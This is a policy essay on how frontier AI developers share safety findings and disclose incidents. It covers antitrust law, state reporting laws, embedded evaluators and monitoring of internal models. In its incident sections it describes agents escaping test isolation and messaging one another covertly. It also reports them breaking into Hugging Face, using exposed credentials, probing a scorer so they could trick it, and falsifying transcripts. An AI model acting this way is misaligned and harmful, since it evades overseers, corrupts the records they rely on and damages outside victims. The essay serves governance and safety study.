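American antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. Courts judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A warning about a flaw in a training method would probably pass that test. An agreement to hold back new models is much riskier because it could look like a limit on output. Just Security adds that public safety is a weak defence even when courts weigh benefits.

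Uncertainty about antitrust law can deter companies from sharing information even when doing so is probably legal. In late 2024 the federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and a company that asks them for an opinion may wait months for an answer. A researcher who has found a flaw cannot wait that long, and may not want to spend a week with the company's lawyers either. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, asked Congress for clearer guidance in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). Just Security quotes him as saying that members "have not had a conversation about how to counter" distillation because of antitrust concerns. Chinese companies' distillation of American models hurts all the leading American developers. If those developers are too nervous to discuss a threat they share, they will probably say even less about their own models' faults.

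Other evidence suggests that the law allows more cooperation than the companies undertake. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have several legal ways to work together on safety. Lehane said that collective safety mattered more than getting an exemption, and the three companies had started work without one. But companies that cooperate still risk being sued. Five days after Kitson's report, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Favorable guidance from federal agencies would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

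The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026, would give companies a legal defence for exchanging information or assistance about listed risks, which include weapons development, theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, and AI that escapes human control. The defence would also cover agreements to delay or limit the development or release of AI, if the companies first notified the Justice Department. Companies that were sued would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial.

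The bill would protect the warning about the training flaw and perhaps the report on the deceptive model, but it fits the dual-use technique badly. A recipient would have to use the technique for security and have reasonable controls to limit other uses. A company can limit its use of a list of attackers' accounts in this way, but if a technique makes models both safer and more useful, a company can hardly train a model with it without gaining both benefits.

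Selective sharing could also create a legal problem. The bill's protection for information sharing does not cover boycotts, and if several leading developers jointly withheld a technique from a company they judged too careless, that company might well call their decision a boycott. The accusation would be harder to sustain if the standard were published and an independent party judged who met it.

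Opponents suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Law360 reported that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity (*FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*) and that the Trump administration later described the request as "moat-digging". These suspicions are most persuasive against agreements to delay models, because companies could use such agreements to protect their existing products. The bill would also keep notices about these agreements from the public, so people outside government might never learn why competitors had held back a model. An exemption only for sharing safety findings would be easier to defend.

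In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Kitson thought Congress was unlikely to pass AI legislation before the end of the year.

### Trade secrets, leaks and free riders

Even with legal permission, companies would still have reasons not to share safety findings. The findings often include details of a model's design, and removing them takes time that the company would rather its researchers spent on other work. The details may also lose trade secret protection if the company shares them without a confidentiality agreement.

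Each additional company that receives a finding makes a leak more likely. If five companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of leaking it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent. A developer should therefore share a dual-use technique only if it could tolerate the technique becoming public. A leak of the training flaw would matter much less, since it would mostly warn more people.

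Companies that use others' safety findings without sharing their own pose a similar problem. If a careless rival uses a warning to fix its model, everyone is safer and the sender has lost almost nothing. But a dual-use technique also helps the rival catch up in capability. The rival may even leave safety research to others and move its own researchers to capability work. Making access depend on contributions would discourage this, but it could also cut off a company that badly needs a warning. The better rule is to share warnings unconditionally and ask for something in return for techniques.

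### Cybersecurity and aviation

Cybersecurity offers an encouraging legal precedent. Just Security recounts that American companies were reluctant to share information about attacks until federal agencies announced in 2014 that antitrust law should not prevent it. Congress enacted similar protection 20 months later. But the protection did not guarantee continued sharing. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the main federal programme fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022.

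Much of what cybersecurity teams exchange is also easier to share than a safety finding about AI. Knowing an internet address that attackers are using helps defenders immediately and doesn't improve a competitor's product. Jailbreaks and suspicious accounts are similar, which may be why the Forum started with them. A company can block an address in minutes, but it may need months to retrain a deceptive model, if it knows how to fix it at all.

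Lehane compared the companies' cooperation to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades. In the late 1990s American airlines, manufacturers and regulators formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studied accidents and agreed on precautions. The risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States fell by 83 per cent over the following ten years, though the team's work was not the only cause. Learning how to prevent a crash does not give an airline a faster aircraft, so it can share the lesson freely. The regulators on the team also had the power to ground aircraft.

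An AI developer can hide a deceptive model that it has never released. Its rivals may have no accident of their own to learn from, so they depend on the developer to tell them about such near misses. Airline crashes, by contrast, are public, and a falling number of deaths shows airlines that their precautions are working.

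## Reporting internal models and incidents to regulators and the public

Regulators and the public can sometimes make a company fix a safety problem, while a rival that learns of the problem can only fix its own model. But whatever a company tells the public also reaches its rivals and attackers. The usual answer is tiered disclosure, in which the public gets a summary, outside assessors get the details under a confidentiality agreement, and regulators get the facts that are too sensitive for anyone else.

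If an unreleased model switched off a monitoring program and then told researchers that the program had crashed, the company could announce that a model in internal use had deceived staff and had been withdrawn from some kinds of work. Assessors could read the full records and try to reproduce the deception. Regulators could also learn which weakness the model had used and which of the company's other systems still had it, details that would help an attacker if published.

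The public has to take the summary on trust unless someone who has seen the details can vouch for it, so assessors need the right to say publicly whether it is fair and whether the company left out anything important. A company should decide who receives each fact based on who could act on it, which means regulators should not always receive the most detail. A state emergency office, for example, may have fewer people who can interpret a model's records than a small nonprofit has.

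### What to report about internal models

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out the questions that reports on internal models should answer. The paper includes any model that does privileged work inside a company, such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining core infrastructure. Earlier definitions covered only models that nobody outside the company could use, so a developer that released a model would no longer have to report on its riskiest internal uses.

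The framework has four categories:

| Category | Example question | Benefit of an answer | Risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, for instance in hacking? | Outsiders can see a jump before the model's release | Rivals learn about unreleased work and may speed up | Tell auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay |
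| Usage | What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? | Outsiders can judge how far a fault might spread | Rivals learn how the company works, and a low figure attracts criticism | Publish the kinds of task, and give trusted assessors the details |
| Safety mitigations | Has the company tested whether a model can fool its monitors? | Experts can find holes that the company missed | Attackers or a misaligned model learn what to evade | Publish the general approach, and send details through secure channels |
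| Governance | Which uses does the company prohibit, and who has access? | Outsiders can judge who controls the models and how carefully | Weak practices embarrass the company, and others may cite them to excuse their own | Publish a summary, and let assessors review the rest in confidence |

Some capability figures raise the same problem as OpenAI's loss curve. The share of computing power that a company devotes to its internal models is a good sign of how far it has automated its research. But rivals who learned that this share had suddenly doubled might shift their own computing power to keep up. Charnock and colleagues would have companies publish such figures only in summary form, or give them to regulators and to assessors bound by confidentiality.

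The amount of internal use matters because a small unreviewed share can still be a lot of work. If internal models make 2,000 changes a week to the training process and experts review 95 per cent of them, 100 unreviewed changes go into the next model each week. An outsider would also want to know whether the models typically run for minutes or for days before a person intervenes.

There is good evidence that outside testers find real faults in safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers also found ways around unreleased safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, which the companies then strengthened. None of this testing required the companies to publish how their safeguards worked. A company can safely describe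 how it trains a model to behave well, but the exact design of a monitor is better shared only with people who will test it.

The remedy for governance is the least complete, because confidentiality can protect a company from bad publicity, but a regulator who reads the details may still find its practices inadequate. Charnock and colleagues concede this but think the benefits outweigh it. For the public, this is hardly a drawback, since finding inadequate practices is much of the reason for having a regulator.

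The paper recommends that companies unwilling to answer every question start with four: what worrying behaviour they look for and how they plan to respond, how their internal models differ from their public ones, what safeguards they use, and what share of the changes to their training process experts review. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents would soon show why it is important to disclose the plan for responding.

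### System cards and risk reports

Developers already publish some of this information in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A system card usually accompanies a release, so a model that does months of research inside a company may not appear in one until the work is over, if ever. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report on internal use at least every 90 days, and sooner if something significant changes.

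Requiring an earlier report when something significant changes is essential. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, so a report on a fixed 90-day schedule could have missed the whole period. But the company would decide what counts as significant, and the same kind of discretion weakened Anthropic's own 30-day rule. The paper discusses a proposal to require a new report whenever something invalidates the company's published safety case. This is a firmer test if the safety case makes definite claims, but events will rarely invalidate a claim as vague as that the company monitors its models appropriately.

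A company could also understate its risks. Charnock and colleagues think it has little incentive to, because its reports form a written record that regulators can later use against it. This seems too optimistic, because regulators can use the record against a dishonest company only if someone can discover the truth. The paper's more convincing answer is that outsiders with access to a company's models, including embedded assessors, can compare its reports with the models they describe. Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR such access to their strongest in-house models for a joint assessment of the risks of internal use.

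### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 brought it close to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, companies can sign a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

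Both state laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place extra duties on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports incidents | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Signatories with the most capable models |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
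| How fast | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | No separate rule |
| Internal use | Large developers send confidential risk summaries every three months | Large developers send confidential risk summaries every three months | A report on each model describes its use, including in developing other models |
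| What the public sees | Large developers' safety frameworks, and a report on each new model | Large developers' safety frameworks, and a report on each new model | Summaries where necessary |

The incident reports themselves are not public. California exempts them from its public records law but lets officials share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York's reports are also exempt (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state can share them with other government bodies, including its attorney general, and will publish an annual report from 2028. Because there are so few frontier developers, an annual report without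 names will either reveal very little or make the companies easy to identify.

A company could report an incident to California in one paragraph. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

The larger limitation is the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds in the state laws require actual harm: a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that does the same, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic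 risk. Deception in a test designed to bring out that behaviour does not count. The model that lied about the monitoring program might qualify, but a model that escaped its test environment without deceiving or injuring anyone probably would not.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and it forbids false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #63*). This gives system cards and risk reports some legal weight. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Since each company writes its own framework, the rule gives its lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

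New York is still setting up its system. Its new office opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

Congress could still override all of these state laws. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a proposal to do so through the annual defence bill (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and by March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft, produced in June by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, that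 would override state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. New York was still preparing to enforce its own law in November. If transformative AI is coming soon, three years is a long time to suspend state reporting rules, unless the federal law that replaces them requires at least as much.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

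In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test and meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but the agents got around both restrictions.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May, well before the attack, an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an investigation, closed some of the security holes and rebuilt the affected system. But the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had found a new way to communicate, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face.

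Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. An alert at OpenAI prompted an investigation on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI connected the activity to the breach. It told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. This conflicts with OpenAI's published timeline, and a court may have to decide which account is right.

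According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was not legally required to tell California about the incident because nobody was hurt and the agents escaped during a safety evaluation. That conclusion may be wrong, because the exception for evaluations applies to tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking. Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions, so a lawyer could argue that the law's deception clause required a report. The EU code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, so OpenAI, which has signed it, may have had to report the incident to the EU.

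OpenAI went public within three days of the alert on 19 July, faster than the state deadlines would have required, but the delay that mattered came before the alert. A 15-day deadline counted from the first observations in late May would have required a report in the first half of June, about a month before the attack. Counted from the alert, the same deadline would have started only after the attack was over. A law that sets a reporting deadline therefore also needs to specify whose knowledge triggers it. If only a senior manager's knowledge counts, a company can meet every deadline without acting on its researchers' warnings.

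OpenAI's first announcement was preliminary. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and wanted OpenAI to release the details for others to study (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*). A week after the announcement, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its models had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on other services during the incident. It published a full technical report on 26 August.

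### What the outside investigation added

The same day, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They drew on six days at OpenAI's offices and more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and took no payment from the company.

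Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also corrected OpenAI's initial explanation that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. This affects the remedy, because a company that thinks its agents were looking for answers may just hide the answers better.

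The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. The agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that they were trying to fool people. But transcripts are the main evidence in any investigation of this kind, and a company or regulator that relies on them alone could one day reconstruct an incident from records the model has altered.

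OpenAI's terms limited what the investigation could establish. The company could redact any non-public information, but the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work and say whether the redactions mattered. They reported no important redactions beyond those they noted. The scope was a more serious limit because it mostly covered one week in July and left out the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems, and how the company had handled its own investigation. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of who noticed the warning signs in May and what they did about them.

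METR has since argued for fuller independent investigations, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. The Decoder reported that these could take weeks or months, though a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. After an air crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board decides what to investigate and can compel the airline to produce records. No public body does this for AI developers, so outside investigators have to accept the terms a company offers.

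### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It is asking for a court order, compensation for losses and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

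According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. It also said that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had found.

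The figure of 80 is alarming but hard to interpret. It could include anything from an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website to another break-in, and its significance depends on whether OpenAI ran 10,000 tests or ten million. In late July OpenAI reported that it had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders could judge that claim if OpenAI published the date, severity and outcome of each incident, which is the sort of detail the state accuses it of withholding.

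### Anthropic's disclosures

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own, beginning nine days after OpenAI's announcement. In four cases, Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

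Anthropic deserves credit for calling the behaviour misaligned when it could have blamed everything on the faulty set-up. But Anthropic made that assessment itself, while OpenAI let outsiders read transcripts and publish their conclusions. The four cases also do not include a separate incident that British government testers reported. OpenAI's disclosure was less voluntary in one respect, because the victim had already announced the breach and was looking for the culprit.

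KQED observed in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and that silence from the others did not mean they had none. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. One company's disclosure seems to have made it easier for others to disclose, or harder to avoid doing so. The sequence could also be a coincidence, since all four companies were testing models that were increasingly capable at hacking at about the same time.

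### Whether penalties teach companies to say less

A company that discloses an incident faces lawsuits and bad publicity, while a company that hides one may get away with it. Let *D* be the cost of disclosing, *H* the larger cost if the company hides the incident and somebody exposes it, and *p* the chance of exposure. A company that cares only about these costs will disclose when

*D* < *p* × *H*.

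If disclosing an incident would cost a company $50 million and being exposed for hiding it would cost $200 million, the company will disclose when the chance of exposure is above 25 per cent. By 20 July OpenAI had strong reason to expect exposure, since Hugging Face was already studying the attack. An escape that touches no outside system is less likely to be exposed. If the chance were 5 per cent, the penalty for hiding the escape would have to exceed $1 billion to make disclosure the cheaper choice.

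California's lawsuit makes disclosure riskier for AI developers, because the state uses OpenAI's admissions against it, and other companies' lawyers will have noticed. It also makes concealment riskier, because much of the complaint is about misleading statements and withheld information. Whether the suit does more harm than good depends on what the courts punish. A large penalty for the 80 incidents would encourage companies to stop counting incidents. Companies would have more reason to answer questions about incidents if the large penalty were for refusing to describe them.

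Companies could respond to a reporting law by monitoring their models less closely. That would be worse than hiding what they find, because then even the company wouldn't know about a problem. Charnock and colleagues raise this danger about public disclosure of internal governance. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, and the company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke in. Another company running such tests might worry that monitors would produce evidence for prosecutors as well as warnings. A reporting law should therefore require monitoring too.

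So far there is little sign that the suit has silenced anyone. OpenAI published its loss curve six days after California sued, although the curve showed its progress rather than its failures. Three weeks is too short a time to tell whether companies will report fewer incidents, and outsiders would have trouble noticing if they did.

### How other industries protect people who report

American aviation has dealt with the same conflict. Since 1976 pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This does not cover crimes or accidents. A separate programme lets airlines avoid fines if they report their own violations before the agency learns of them and then fix the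 cause.

In medicine, US law protects the analysis of a mistake more than the facts. Under a 2005 federal law, hospitals can report errors to patient safety organisations, and courts generally cannot force them to hand over those reports. An injured patient can still obtain the medical records and sue. In cybersecurity, a 2015 law shields companies from some lawsuits over sharing information about attacks. Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill would extend that law through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

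These arrangements suggest treating near misses in AI differently from accidents that harm someone. A model that escapes its test environment but reaches nobody else's systems is a near miss, and regulators would learn more from many confidential reports of near misses than from an occasional prosecution. The break-in at Hugging Face was an accident with a victim, and aviation's protections would not have covered it. A company that harms someone should not gain immunity by promptly reporting what it did.

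California and New York have adopted only part of this bargain. They protect employees who blow the whistle and keep companies' reports from the public, but either state's attorney general can receive a report and could use it in a lawsuit against the company. Lawmakers could extend the duty to report to near misses and bar prosecutors from using a prompt report as evidence, while leaving the company's logs and internal messages open to subpoena. Reporting an incident would then be much safer for the company than hiding it, because prosecutors could still find the incident in the logs.

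## Monitoring one's own models and other developers' projects

Reporting laws and agreements to share safety findings do little good if no one monitors the models, because a developer can report only what it notices. OpenAI, for example, was not monitoring the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

Agreements to limit AI need monitoring even more. A developer that stops at an agreed limit loses its lead if a rival secretly carries on, so it will want to check that the rival has stopped too. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no system of inspections, and then secretly built the world's largest biological weapons programme.

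### Watching a company's own models

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company monitors its models from training to release. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI now monitors frontier models in almost every setting, including every internal use in which a model can operate tools. Before the summer's changes, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and the reinforcement learning of frontier models, which it considered the riskiest work. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of hacking ability, which was outside both areas.

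The triggers for an alert depend on the model's stage of development. Models in training are supposed to have no internet access, so if a monitor detects that one has reached the internet, it pages security staff and stops the job automatically. Once employees use a model for ordinary work, it can legitimately access the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. The monitors then check especially for models that take data out of the company or send confidential information to the wrong place. This is harder because the monitor has to distinguish leaks from normal messages. For staff who use Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, a separate system normally reviews risky-looking actions and refers them back to the user.

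On 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI used a fault in the network's set-up to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. It then halted the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. OpenAI has a central control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Most of the delay came between the start of the review and the end of the job, so the system helps only if someone decides quickly to use it.

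People hesitate to act on alerts partly because most alerts about rare events are false. Suppose a company's agents do a million tasks a day and ten involve serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand, will raise about 1,009 alerts a day, of which fewer than 1 per cent will be real. The company can therefore stop jobs automatically only when the signal is clear, as with forbidden internet access, and needs people to review the other alerts.

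After the security staff, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may be the next to hear of a serious problem. The group consists of OpenAI leaders and can review decisions at each stage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leadership reject the group's advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Any employee can propose that OpenAI make an incident public, and if people disagree, the advisory group decides. OpenAI therefore warns people outside the company only if it chooses to or the law requires it.

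Monitors also miss things. METR reported in October that one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. More capable models may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI notes, for example, that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. If models reveal less of their reasoning as they improve, a month without alerts will become weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. OpenAI tries to track this by testing how easy each model is to monitor, during training and before release.

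Monitoring models in use can reveal faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff found new kinds of failure that existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests. But such monitoring finds a fault only after the model has misbehaved on the company's own systems.

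### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Outsiders used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can test those procedures by questioning the model.

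On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers; Goodfire, which tries to understand models by examining their internal workings; and METR and Transluce, nonprofits that evaluate models.

| Assessor | What it will examine | How it will work |
|---|---|---|
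| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether monitors would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run |
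| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site, with a public report |

According to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI offers the assessors some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. Transluce gets a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and can read their raw reasoning. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot but objected that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September.

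If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee. It can also take concerns directly to the committee, bypassing the managers it is assessing. The committee is independent of those managers, but it belongs to the board of OpenAI's foundation, so it is not an outside arbitrator.

OpenAI's rules on conflicts of interest include disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually stop people from moving straight between an assessor and the company it assessed. OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team, so it can screen them for security risks and conflicts. A company could also use this power to exclude a tough critic. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful of the four. Mowshowitz thought its role looked a lot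 like contract work, and cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined the offer.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, from what it publishes, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI's protocols also include disclosure periods, which in computer security give a company time to fix a weakness before anyone publishes it.

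Transluce accepted a stricter limit, under which it may not publish results about internal-only models. If it found that an unreleased model had deceived its developers, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee, but the public wouldn't find out until OpenAI released the model or disclosed the problem itself. If a company never meant to release the model, as with Anthropic's Model 2, a rule like this would keep the finding secret indefinitely, which is a serious flaw in a scheme meant to let outsiders see what happens before release.

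Even so, the new terms are better than those of the contracts described in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Under those contracts, assessors needed written approval to publish anything and had to keep the contract's terms confidential. Assessors can now describe their working conditions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". This will help readers tell whether an assessor found no problems or didn't get to look for them.

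### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further and begun giving METR employee-like access, as it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), they can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and the company has no veto over their risk analysis. However, it can require them to redact some sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes.

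Anthropic considers some evidence commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so it shows that evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. It also wants outsiders to check the figures it publishes. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three kinds of figures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

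The first large test of the arrangement came on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that disclosing it could speed up other developers. METR was free to reveal that Anthropic had made these redactions, and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

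Redactions had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The reports' different subjects probably explain this. The earlier report was about whether AI agents inside the companies might misbehave, while the November one was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Evidence about research speed is likely to include the methods that are working best, so the public may see least of the evidence on how fast transformative AI is approaching.

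METR has criticised Anthropic in public, which is better evidence of its independence than a policy would be. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied partly on a survey about staff's use of the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

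METR still relies on developers' goodwill. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess and should not depend on it financially, but METR depends on Anthropic for access, and it also works inside OpenAI. An organisation that needs access to every developer has a reason to soften its criticism. METR also cannot make a company act on that criticism. An older statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, denied that METR had meant to claim it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight.

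American bank regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks, and a bank cannot make them leave. If a law gave AI assessors a similar right to stay, they would no longer need the company's permission. But the law would not stop them from gradually adopting the company's point of view, as critics say bank examiners have.

### What a developer can learn about its rivals

A developer has no right to place assessors inside a rival company, but it can lawfully learn a lot from outside. It can test a rival's released models, within their terms of use, and guess a model's size from its speed and price. Job advertisements show where a rival is expanding. A developer can also hire a rival's former employees, as long as it does not use them to obtain trade secrets.

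Data centres are hard to hide because building permits, electricity contracts and satellite photographs show where companies are building them. The research group Epoch AI uses such records to estimate how much power the largest sites can supply. Publicly traded companies must also tell investors how much they spend.

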